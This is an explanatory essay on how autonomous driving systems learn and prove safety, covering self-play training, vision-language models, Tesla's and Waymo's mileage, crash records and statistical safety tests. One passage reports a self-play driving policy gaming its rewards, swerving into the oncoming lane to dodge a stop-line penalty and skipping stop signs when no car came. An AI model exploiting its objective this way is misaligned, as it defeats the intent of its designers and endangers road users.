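Self-play, the method AlphaZero used to learn chess, avoids the shortage of recordings. Many copies of one policy drive around a simulated town, each trying to reach its destination without crashing, and the policy learns from all their results. As it improves, the traffic around it improves too, which makes training harder without anyone designing harder scenarios.

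The most striking result for driving is Gigaflow, introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). It covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which is nearly four times Waymo's published driverless total. The trained policy went more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). By comparison, American drivers have one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres nationally, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025).

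Gigaflow's figure comes from simulated roads on which every other driver was a copy of the same policy. Copies can settle on conventions that human drivers don't share, such as who goes first at a narrow gap. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested policies after up to 100 billion steps of self-play, both among their own copies and among cars that followed a simple rule for keeping distance. More training did not close the gap between the results in these two settings. Gigaflow reduced this problem by giving each simulated driver a different mix of rewards, so that the policy met both cautious and reckless drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) still lists divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and keeps its policy close to a model of human driving.

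Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow that they could eventually run on a car in their city. They trained on a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, using one graphics processor for eight to ten days and a network a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. On a standard set of simulated routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The transformer policy, which scored 29, avoided other cars and pedestrians about as well as Gigaflow but lost most of its points on traffic rules and on completing the route.

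Its violations show how literally a policy follows its rewards. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations inspected, the car had swung into the oncoming lane to go round the line. Most of the others arose because the two simulators define the offence differently. The policy also ignored stop signs unless another car was coming, because its rewards did not encourage stopping. Human recordings already contain such habits, but in self-play an engineer has to notice that they are missing.

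*TerraZero* (2026) points out other limits of Gigaflow, which trained only on invented maps and made every road user obey the same physics. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own physics and goals, and uses no recorded driving.

Gigaflow also received a list of the objects around it, whereas a car has to work from camera images. Rowe and colleagues first trained a teacher by self-play on such lists. They then used DAgger to transfer its skill to a network that took simple images of coloured boxes as input, and finally adapted that network's vision to real images. In a realistic simulator, the network scored 38.5, slightly above the 35.7 of the same network trained on human paths. On the most extreme scenes, it scored 21.6 and the human-trained version scored 32.5, so human recordings still seem to contain something that self-play misses.

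Self-play weakens premise 3 because it offers a fast way to learn to drive. It also weakens the argument for pooling, because it generates its experience on computers and a company with a small fleet can use it. It came too late to explain any progress before 2025. Its published results come almost entirely from simulation, and a fleet's recordings remain the obvious way to check whether simulated drivers behave like real ones.

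### General models

Companies can also start with a vision-language model already trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts from outside driving. Such a model can, to some extent, recognize a scooter or interpret a "road closed" sign before engineers train it further on driving. Waymo's EMMA, for example, uses the Gemini model to detect objects, interpret the road and plan a path within one network.

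Xu and colleagues made it possible to compare such systems on rare scenes. Human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A system receives the score of the rated path it follows most closely, minus a deduction if it strays too far, but never less than 4. Poutine, which builds on the open vision-language model Qwen2.5, scored 7.99, the highest among systems with published reports. Two others built on the same model scored 7.56 and 7.74. Swin-Trajectory, a small network with no language model, scored 7.54, slightly better than Waymo's simple baseline built on Gemini.

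In this test, general knowledge gave at most a modest advantage, and how a team trained its model mattered as much as whether the model had such knowledge. But the vision-language systems gained more from additional driving datasets than systems of another type did, and Xu and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning lets these systems use lessons from differently equipped cars. The test is open-loop, so it can't show whether any of the systems would drive well. It also relies on 12 hours of recordings, which outside researchers keep reusing. *HERMES* (2026), for example, uses them to develop a vision-language system meant to recognise risk. How much common sense such models already have about driving is still disputed.

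World models predict how a whole scene will develop, often as video, so they can serve as simulators. An early one, from 2023, trained on 4,700 hours of driving, and its video improved as the model and its compute grew. Waymo's simulator, based on Genie 3, also draws on video from outside driving. A good enough world model would let a policy practise the falling scooter thousands of times with a scooter and rider that respond. Neither the replayed traffic of 2022 nor the boxes used in self-play could offer this. The benefit depends on whether the simulated scooter falls as a real one would, and a model is least reliable where its training data were sparse.

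### The computer in the car

A policy has to run many times a second on the car's own computer, whatever computers the company used to train it. ChauffeurNet took 160 milliseconds to produce one plan on a processor built for data centres, and a car at 35 miles an hour travels eight feet in that time.

It helps that good driving models are small. The largest model in Waymo's scaling study has 118 million parameters, or about 236 megabytes at two bytes each. It predicts the future in 22 steps, each of which requires rereading more than half of its parameters, so making ten plans a second would mean reading about 30 gigabytes a second. That is roughly a seventh of the memory bandwidth of Tesla's newer chip, but slightly more than the older chip's total bandwidth.

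General models are much harder to fit on a car's computer. The smallest vision version of Qwen2.5 has about 3 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes. The model generates its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read every parameter for each piece, so Tesla's newer chip could produce at most 37 pieces a second. If the model reasoned for a hundred pieces before choosing a path, a car at 35 miles an hour would travel about 140 feet in that time. Engineers can compress the model, skip the written reasoning, or use a large model in the data centre to train a smaller one for the car. Each of these methods loses some of the ability that made the large model attractive.

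Baniodeh and colleagues found that, when computing is limited, a small model that generates many possible futures and groups them can match a larger model that generates few. Beyond a certain point, the larger model uses the same amount of computation better. They suggest adjusting the number of futures to the scene, so that a car would consider a handful on an empty road and save the rest of its computing for a crowded junction.

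## Tesla and Waymo: did more pooled miles bring driverless service sooner?

No company has pooled more driving than Tesla, yet Waymo removed the human from its cars years earlier, so the size of the pool did not decide when driverless service could begin. Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs to the public in October 2020. Tesla first carried passengers with no employee in the car in January 2026, after its customers had driven more than 7 billion supervised miles.

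Sacra's investor research report *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* describes Waymo as launching in a limited area that it has validated, widening that area, and then moving on to the next city. Tesla sells supervised driving nearly everywhere, collects recordings from about 7 million customers' cars, and wants one general system to run both those cars and its robotaxis. Tesla's plan therefore depends much more heavily than Waymo's does on premises 1 to 3, namely that pooled experience reaches one learner, contains the rare situations and makes the driving better.

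### Billions of supervised miles

The Tesla column below adds up the yearly figures in Briefly's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles*, except for the last entry, which comes from Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026). Basenor also reports that 5 billion of those 13 billion miles were urban. Waymo's 2024 entry is an estimate based on Reuters' *Alphabet's Waymo picks up speed as Tesla robotaxi service expands* (2025), which reported that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 after doubling its total in about six months.

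| Through the end of | Tesla customers' supervised miles | Waymo's driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 million | under 1 million |
| 2022 | 86 million | about 1 million |
| 2023 | 756 million | more than 7.1 million |
| 2024 | 3.0 billion | about 50 million |
| 2025 | 7.3 billion | 170.7 million |
| Mid-2026 | 13 billion (early August) | 271.3 million (June) |

Waymo had driven about 20 million miles, nearly all supervised, by January 2020. Tesla's customers passed that figure during 2022. By the spring of 2026 they were adding about 29 million miles a day, according to Particle.news' *Tesla’s FSD Supervised Fleet Tops 10 Billion Miles, Hitting Musk’s Data Target*. At that rate, they drive as many miles in under ten days as Waymo has driven in total without a driver.

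Tesla's own figures for supervised miles in 2025 differ. Its *Article 39*, a document supporting its requests for exemptions from vehicle rules, gives nearly 2 billion, less than half of the 4.25 billion in Briefly's series. The lower figure may cover only part of the fleet, but it is still about 16 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars covered that year.

Musk has twice estimated how many miles Tesla would need. In his 2016 plan for the company, he expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion. In January 2026 he said that safe unsupervised driving at scale might take roughly 10 billion, because of the long tail of rare situations. Electrek called this moving the goalposts, which is a little harsh, since the first number was about regulators and the second about the software. Tesla passed 6 billion miles in the autumn of 2025 and 10 billion the following spring, but its customers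 still have to supervise their cars.

Both targets look high by the waiting-time formula for rare hazards. A fleet that has driven 300 million miles has a 95% chance of having met a hazard that occurs once every 100 million miles, about how often human drivers have a fatal crash. Tesla's customers passed 300 million miles in 2023. Unless the cars failed to save the clips that mattered, premise 2 had largely come true for Tesla by then, yet Tesla kept an employee or a customer in every car for more than two years longer. A shortage of encounters probably doesn't explain that delay.

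Tesla's enormous lead in data may have given it only a small advantage. At the end of 2025 its total was about 42 times Waymo's, and the formula that Zheng and colleagues fitted to driving models suggests that 42 times the data would roughly halve the error. That is about a third of one of Karpathy's "nines", each of which is a tenfold improvement. The comparison is loose, because Zheng and colleagues measured distance from a human driver's path and Tesla trains on only a fraction of what its cars' cameras capture. Still, a sensor or a better training method could easily cut the error by more than half.

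### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in about a dozen Model Y cars, each with an employee aboard. In July Musk told investors that Tesla would probably offer rides to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators approved (CleanTechnica, *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss*, 2025). In early 2026 InsideEVs reported 44 active cars in Austin, where Musk had forecast 500.

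Tesla gave its first rides without an employee in the car on 22 January 2026, and growth stayed slow for months. In May, new Texas rules required companies to register their automated vehicles, and the register listed 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymo cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). In June Tesla ran driverless service in Austin, Dallas and Houston. By early September it had added Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but California's permit rules still required an employee in its Bay Area cars (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026).

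Then the miles rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla's driverless total | Time to double, at the pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | 31 days |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 28 days |
| 2 December | 10 million, if all were driverless | 27 days |

The October figure is a conversion of the 4.99 million kilometres in Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, as summarised in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). The report covers seven cities in three states, including California, so it may include some supervised miles.

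The December figure is harder to interpret. Tesla said on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles, but gave no details. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the total might include rides with an employee aboard or testing before paid service began. The total fits the earlier trend, but if every mile was driverless, Tesla must have driven about 1.5 million in the last week of November. Kothari cites a count of just over 1,300 cars from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project, so each car would have had to cover more than 1,100 miles that week, compared with about 1,000 for a Waymo car. Some of those 1,300 cars are also in the Bay Area with employees aboard. Some of the 10 million miles were therefore probably supervised, unless the count misses many cars.

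In October Musk declared that Tesla had beaten Waymo, saying it "was never a real contest". He was commenting on a Robotaxi Tracker chart of driverless miles in Austin, on which Tesla had 438,000 for the week ending 18 October and Waymo had 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months late. Across the country, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring, seven times as many. Tesla drove only about 120,000 of its miles that week outside Austin.

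### The "false summit"

Waymo has its own explanation of why Tesla's billions of miles didn't help more. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which Waymo published in August 2026, describes gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver as "a false summit". According to the post, a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because driving alone exposes it to situations that a human or a simulator would "unconsciously smooth over".

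If a supervised car hesitates at a four-way stop, its owner presses the accelerator, the car goes through, and nothing else happens. A driverless car might sit there until the drivers behind go round it, and the company then has a recording of a problem it needs to solve. Owners also tend to switch the system off where they don't trust it, so the pool contains less of the driving that is hardest for the software.

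The post doesn't name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* matched the post's lessons to Tesla's decisions one by one. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observed that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would reward the company with the longest record of driverless driving.

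Waymo's history is evidence against a strong version of the argument. Waymo opened in Phoenix with well under a million driverless miles, so it must have prepared its cars mostly through supervised driving, closed courses and simulation.

Supervised miles have one advantage for training. When a Tesla customer brakes because the car hasn't, the recording captures both a situation that the policy's own driving led to and a human's correction. The DAgger method collects this kind of example, and Tesla gets it from real roads at no cost. But Tesla gets one only when the customer notices the mistake, and the recording can't show what the car would have done if the customer hadn't braked.

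Supervised miles are therefore less useful for testing than for training. A company can't tell how often its software would crash by itself from drives in which a person was there to prevent crashes. On this reading, Tesla's pooled miles helped it with premise 3 but much less with premise 4 (showing that the driving is safe enough).

### Cameras, lidar and maps

The companies' cars also use different sensors. Tesla's rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's combine cameras with lidar and with radar, which works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A network given only camera images has to learn to judge distance, so part of Tesla's larger pool of driving data goes into learning what lidar measures directly.

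Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had compared models with and without some of the sensors, and that its cars saw far better with all three. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much", he said. Waymo ran these comparisons itself, on models designed around all three sensors, so they don't show how well a company can do after years of work on cameras alone.

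Waymo's detailed maps help in a similar way. They let Waymo start validating its software for a new area earlier, and on the road they leave more of the computer's capacity for what has changed, such as a detour. Waymo also has a separate program that checks each path its driving software proposes and can reject one that would break a traffic law or risk a collision. Tesla, like the younger companies Wayve and Waabi, relies on an end-to-end network. Thirumalai said Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at its operating scale.

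The record of other companies supports the view that sensors mattered. Cruise, Zoox and Baidu all ran cars with nobody at the wheel before Tesla did. All three used lidar, and none had a fleet of customers' cars like Tesla's, so a small pool of miles was evidently enough to start driverless service when the cars had rich sensors. Tesla took longer but also started, using cameras alone, so the choice of sensors may have affected when driverless service began more than whether it was possible.

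The companies' choices also mattered. Google decided in 2013 to build only cars that would never need a human to take over, and then opened its service in wide, quiet suburbs. Tesla was selling a product that had to work on almost any road, partly on older computers that can't run its best software. Because a human driver could take over, the product was useful long before it was reliable, so Tesla had less reason to eliminate the rarest failures in any one place.

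Tesla wasn't especially slow when measured from its own start. It told buyers in 2016 that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and removed the employee from the car a little over nine years later. Google's project took just under nine years to begin testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and almost twelve to open to the public. Tesla had advantages that Google lacked in 2009, including much better learning methods, but Tesla's late start accounts for a good part of the five-year gap.

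### Will Tesla scale faster?

Karpathy expects Tesla to come out ahead. In the interview with Patel, he attributed Waymo's early lead to the number of sensors on its cars and called Tesla's strategy more scalable. He ran Tesla's self-driving work for five years, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also knows better than most how the system learns.

The figures since July 2026 are the best evidence for his view. Tesla reached a million driverless miles about seven months after its first ride without an employee, while Waymo took more than five years from its first tests with an empty driver's seat. Tesla's total then doubled roughly every four weeks, whereas Waymo's took over three months to double at the fastest pace in its published figures.

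Some of that speed comes from Tesla arriving after Waymo, which had already persuaded regulators and passengers in Texas to accept cars without drivers. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do. Tesla also builds its own cars, so it can add them to the service as fast as it is willing to.

Supporters of Tesla argue that its software is close to driving well anywhere, and that it would then soon overtake Waymo. Electrek replied in August that there was no clear evidence of this. Tesla's growth since then is some evidence, but most of its miles are in Austin, and Tesla would have little reason to concentrate them in one city if its software drove equally well everywhere.

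### The dispute over Tesla's crashes

Fast growth counts in Tesla's favour only if its cars are safe. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including many minor ones. The table shows driverless or monitored miles per reported crash. A monitored car has a Tesla employee aboard who can stop it.

| Cars and period | Miles | Crashes reported | Miles per crash |
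|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, monitored, to autumn 2025 | 250,000 | 4 | 62,500 |
| Tesla, monitored, to February 2026 | 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 |
| Tesla, driverless, to late July 2026 | 380,000 | 9 | 42,000 |
| Tesla, driverless, August and September 2026 | about 1.6 million | 15 | 107,000 |
| Waymo, to autumn 2025 | 125 million | 1,267 | 98,600 |

The first and last rows come from Electrek, and the second comes from EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). The crash counts in the other two rows come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) in Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla.

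In early 2026 critics compared the robotaxis' 14 crashes in 800,000 miles with the human record. By Tesla's own figure, a typical human has one collision, including minor ones, every 229,000 miles, or three or four in 800,000 miles. By that measure the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. Using NHTSA's figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, they crashed nearly nine times as often, but that comparison is unfair because most of the crashes companies report would never be reported to the police if a human were driving.

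The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, estimated that only 22% of 736 reported crashes, mostly from Waymo and Cruise, were serious enough for the police to record. If the same share applies to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes were that serious. An average human driver would have had 1.6 such crashes over the same distance, and would have three or more about one time in five by chance. The record is therefore weak evidence that Tesla's software drove worse than a human. It is even weaker evidence that the software drove well, because employees were watching and nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes they prevented.

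Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* (2026), from a seller of Tesla accessories, defends Tesla's record. It counts 17 incidents through March 2026, none major, and only six in which Tesla's system was wholly or partly at fault. Outsiders had trouble checking such judgements. In February, EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) found that Tesla had withheld the descriptions of all its crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo and Zoox published theirs. Tesla had also added an injury and a hospital stay to one report five months after filing it.

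Tesla's driverless crash rate fell by more than half in August and September. Motorhead describes the 15 driverless crashes in those two months as a surge, but Tesla also drove about four times as many driverless miles as in all the months before. Its crash rate since August is close to Waymo's, though the comparison is rough because Waymo's crashes go back several years and may include some with test drivers aboard.

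Tesla's public statements are hard to reconcile with these reports. In July its head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), although Tesla reported nine driverless crashes between May and July. Tesla may not have considered those crashes notable. In its October safety report, Tesla claimed no injuries in 3.1 million miles and estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. But Motorhead found one driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla may have left it out under its own rules, but the two accounts can't both be complete. Even one injury crash in 2 million miles would be well below the human rate of about six that Tesla's benchmark implies, though a single event is weak evidence.

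Five reports describe crashes in which a remote employee was steering the car, three of them after the service went driverless. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Motorhead found no crash with a remote employee steering in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a person controls the car, but the miles still count as driverless because nobody is in it.

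The two-seat Cybercab, which Tesla introduced in Austin in September, had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened during driverless service, at about 5 miles an hour or less. The two that involved injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

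Tesla reports that its customers' cars have one major collision every 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Tesla admits that its method relies on assumptions, because it and the government collect crash data differently. Even a perfect method would measure the software and an attentive human together, so it couldn't predict how the software would do alone.

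### What two companies can settle

Tesla pooled more miles than Waymo but started driverless service later, so having the most pooled miles doesn't guarantee being first. The two companies also differ in sensors, maps, software design, starting date and the size of the area they tried to serve. The comparison can't show which of these differences delayed Tesla, and nobody has tested them separately, for example by putting Waymo's sensors on Tesla's fleet. Without its billions of pooled miles, Tesla might have started even later.

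The figures for 2027 should be more informative. If Tesla's driverless total keeps doubling every four weeks, and the December figure really is driverless, its weekly miles will pass Waymo's spring rate of 3.9 million by about mid-January. Even if growth slowed to Waymo's early pace, doubling every three months or so, Tesla would reach that rate around April, though Waymo is growing too. Karpathy's prediction would look right if Tesla did this with its miles spread over many cities, but not if most of them stayed in Austin.

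Injury crashes will be better evidence about the false summit than mileage. At Waymo's recent rate, 10 million driverless miles would produce about seven crashes with a reported injury, compared with nearly 40 for human drivers over the same distance in Waymo's cities. NHTSA's reports for the last months of 2026 should be enough to show where Tesla falls between those rates. If Tesla's rate is close to Waymo's, its supervised miles prepared it better than Waymo suggested in its post.

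If cameras are the main limit on Tesla's service, its cars should crash or stop working more often in darkness, fog, heavy rain and low sun. Tesla should also be slow to extend its hours, which in October ran only from six in the morning until midnight. A decision to add lidar or radar would be stronger evidence that cameras are the limit.

The most informative event would be Tesla letting customers' own cars drive themselves unsupervised, which Musk had expected no earlier than the last quarter of 2026. Tesla can't choose the streets those cars use. If it allowed this in many states during 2027 and crashes stayed rare, its pooled miles would have produced the result Musk predicted, about ten years after he predicted it.

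## Proving that the driving is safe enough

In 2020, the year Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public, its cars drove about 74,000 driverless miles there, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Human drivers on those streets have roughly two injury crashes per million miles, so an average human driver would have had an 87% chance of driving that far without one. Waymo's software may already have been safer than human drivers, but 74,000 miles were far too few to tell.

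Premise 4, that a company can show its driving is safe enough, therefore requires more than safe driving. A car can be safe before anyone has evidence that it is. Regulators and passengers may also accept a car on weak evidence, or distrust it despite good evidence. Pooling helps provide the evidence, because every car runs the same policy, so each mile one car drives tests them all. But people care most about whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and finding that out takes an enormous number of miles.

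### The RAND calculation

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety (Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*). If a fleet has p deaths per mile on average, its chance of driving m miles without a death is (1 − p)^m, or very nearly e^(−pm). The same formula gives the wait for a rare hazard. The human rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p = 1.09 × 10^−8.

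To be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company must drive them so far without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. If p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10^−8 deaths per mile and m is the number of miles driven, then e^(−pm) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 / p = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^−8), which is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

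Waymo drove about 6.1 million driverless miles in the nine months after January 2023. At that pace, it would have needed 34 years to drive the 275 million miles that the test requires if no one dies. At its 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would need 16 or 17 months. Waymo's published total must have passed 275 million early in July 2026, but by then two people had died in crashes involving its cars. The test requires 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two.

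The required mileage also depends on what is counted and on the confidence level. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argued that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That change raises the requirement to 291 million miles. Accepting 50% confidence lowers it to 67 million.

It takes far longer to show that a car is slightly better than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths. Over that distance, there would be about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 with the better cars. A count of 43 typically varies by chance by about 6.6 either way (its square root), so a gap of 11 is only just big enough to rule out luck. At Waymo's 2026 pace, 5 billion miles would take 25 years. Cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, however, would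 have an 87% chance of passing the 95% test within 578 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. They were plainly right about deaths, but their conclusion is less clearly right about injuries for a fleet the size of Waymo's.

### Crashes common enough to count

The rarer an outcome is among human drivers, the more miles a company needs before its absence is good evidence of safety. The table applies RAND's formula to milder outcomes, using Waymo's estimates of human rates on the streets where it drives.

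| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one, for 95% confidence | Time at the 2023 pace | Time at the 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 5 weeks | under 2 days |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million | under 3 months | 3 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 21 months | 26 days |
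| Death (RAND's rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 34 years | 16 to 17 months |

Every fleet has some injury crashes, which lengthens the wait for proof, but the wait is still short when the fleet is much safer than human drivers. Waymo reported no injuries in its first million driverless miles. A fleet crashing at the human rate would have had a 14% chance of the same result if it had driven all those miles in Phoenix, and about a 0.1% chance if it had driven them all in San Francisco, so the strength of the evidence depends on how Waymo divided the miles between the two cities. With 7.1 million miles of data by October 2023, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers.

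### Whether old miles still count

Each new software version has to be shown to be safe enough, because the miles already driven are evidence only about the versions that drove them. Waymo's fleet had an excellent crash record when it received the August 2025 update that made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

Suppose Waymo replaced its software every six weeks. At its 2026 pace, each version would drive about 23 million miles. Human drivers would have about 87 injury crashes over that distance, including about five with a serious injury. Waymo could therefore compare each version's injury rate and, roughly, its serious-injury rate with those of human drivers, but no version would be in use long enough to compare death rates.

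Waymo pools the miles of all its versions, arguing that dividing them would weaken the statistics and that safety researchers routinely combine data on automatic emergency braking from several carmakers. Pooling is reasonable if the versions change gradually, and the newest driving makes up most of the total anyway. Waymo's results also allow a rough check on the newer versions. It reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers through December 2025, 94% through March 2026 and 95% through June. These percentages are consistent with a count that stayed at three while the mileage grew. If so, the versions of early 2026 drove 100 million miles without adding a confirmed serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about 21 over that distance.

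### Deciding before the proof

Waymo opened to the public three years before it could show statistically that its cars caused fewer injuries, so it had to base that decision on other evidence, some of it from supervised driving. Because a test driver who takes over may prevent a crash, engineers simulate what the software would have done and count the simulated collisions along with the real ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million supervised miles, enough to detect moderate or large differences in the two mildest grades of collision but not in the worse ones. Waymo's car ran into the back of another vehicle in only one collision, a simulated one in which the other vehicle had cut in and immediately braked.

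Waymo also tests its software in scenarios where another road user creates the danger, and compares the outcome with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. In another study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because the first is close to guaranteed for a car that obeys speed limits and red lights. Neither result covers new kinds of crash that the software might cause and humans don't.

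Companies use such evidence to support each step of a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's safety case. Its standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves open how much risk is reasonable.

Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) listed the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release. For one of them, Waymo predicts the new version's collisions per million miles at each level of severity, and compares these rates with a human benchmark and with earlier versions. Another covers "impeded progress", meaning how often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or delays other vehicles. Reviewers also consider how often the company still discovers new scenarios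 of the most dangerous types, since frequent discoveries suggest that many more remain.

Waymo's reviewers look at the evidence from each method side by side instead of combining it into one number, because Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up so many different sources of harm. Zoox calculates a combined risk for the software's driving, the vehicle itself and the company's operations, and checks the total against its targets before every safety-relevant release (CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026)). A single total is easier to audit, but it is only as reliable as its weakest estimate, and the estimates for rare disasters are bound to be weak.

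The 2025 paper leaves out Waymo's numerical targets, so outsiders can see which subjects the company examines but not what counts as a pass. Compliance with traffic rules was already one of the criteria when Waymo released the faulty school-bus update a few months after the paper, so the process can miss an important fault.

Companies could still open a service after RAND's result, but they couldn't wait for proof of safety first. A careful company was left to drive a little, check the results and then drive more. The first statistical evidence on injuries came in during Waymo's fastest growth, in 2023 and early 2024. California also allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco in that period, so the timing doesn't show whether Waymo grew because it was more confident in its safety or because it had permission.

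### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had published results for 271.3 million driverless miles in five markets. It counted 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% below the human benchmark (about 180 instead of 1,023), and crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% below it. The counts include every such crash in which a moving or waiting Waymo car made contact with something, whoever was at fault.

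| Market | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Serious crashes: Waymo | Serious crashes: expected of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 1 | 9 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 2 | 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0 | 4 |
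| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 0 | 2 |

(The serious-crash counts by market follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages.)

Waymo's injury rate varies by less than a factor of two across its five markets, while the human benchmark varies by more than a factor of three. Waymo's advantage over human drivers looks much larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mainly because human drivers crash so often on the San Francisco streets where Waymo operates. Waymo's injury rate is highest in Los Angeles.

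Waymo's 95% confidence intervals show how much of a difference could be luck. With 3 serious crashes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. For injury crashes the range is much narrower, roughly 79% to 85%. The result from a single small market is weak evidence. Atlanta's "100% fewer" serious crashes means there were none where human drivers would have had about two, but average human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time over the same distance.

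Waymo's safety gains vary by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93. The gain was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most Waymo crashes, the other driver runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes, reported between August 2025 and March 2026, that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a red light. Unexpected braking by the Waymo may have contributed to a couple of these crashes. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind about 40% less often per mile than they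 hit human-driven cars, although chance could just about explain that difference.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

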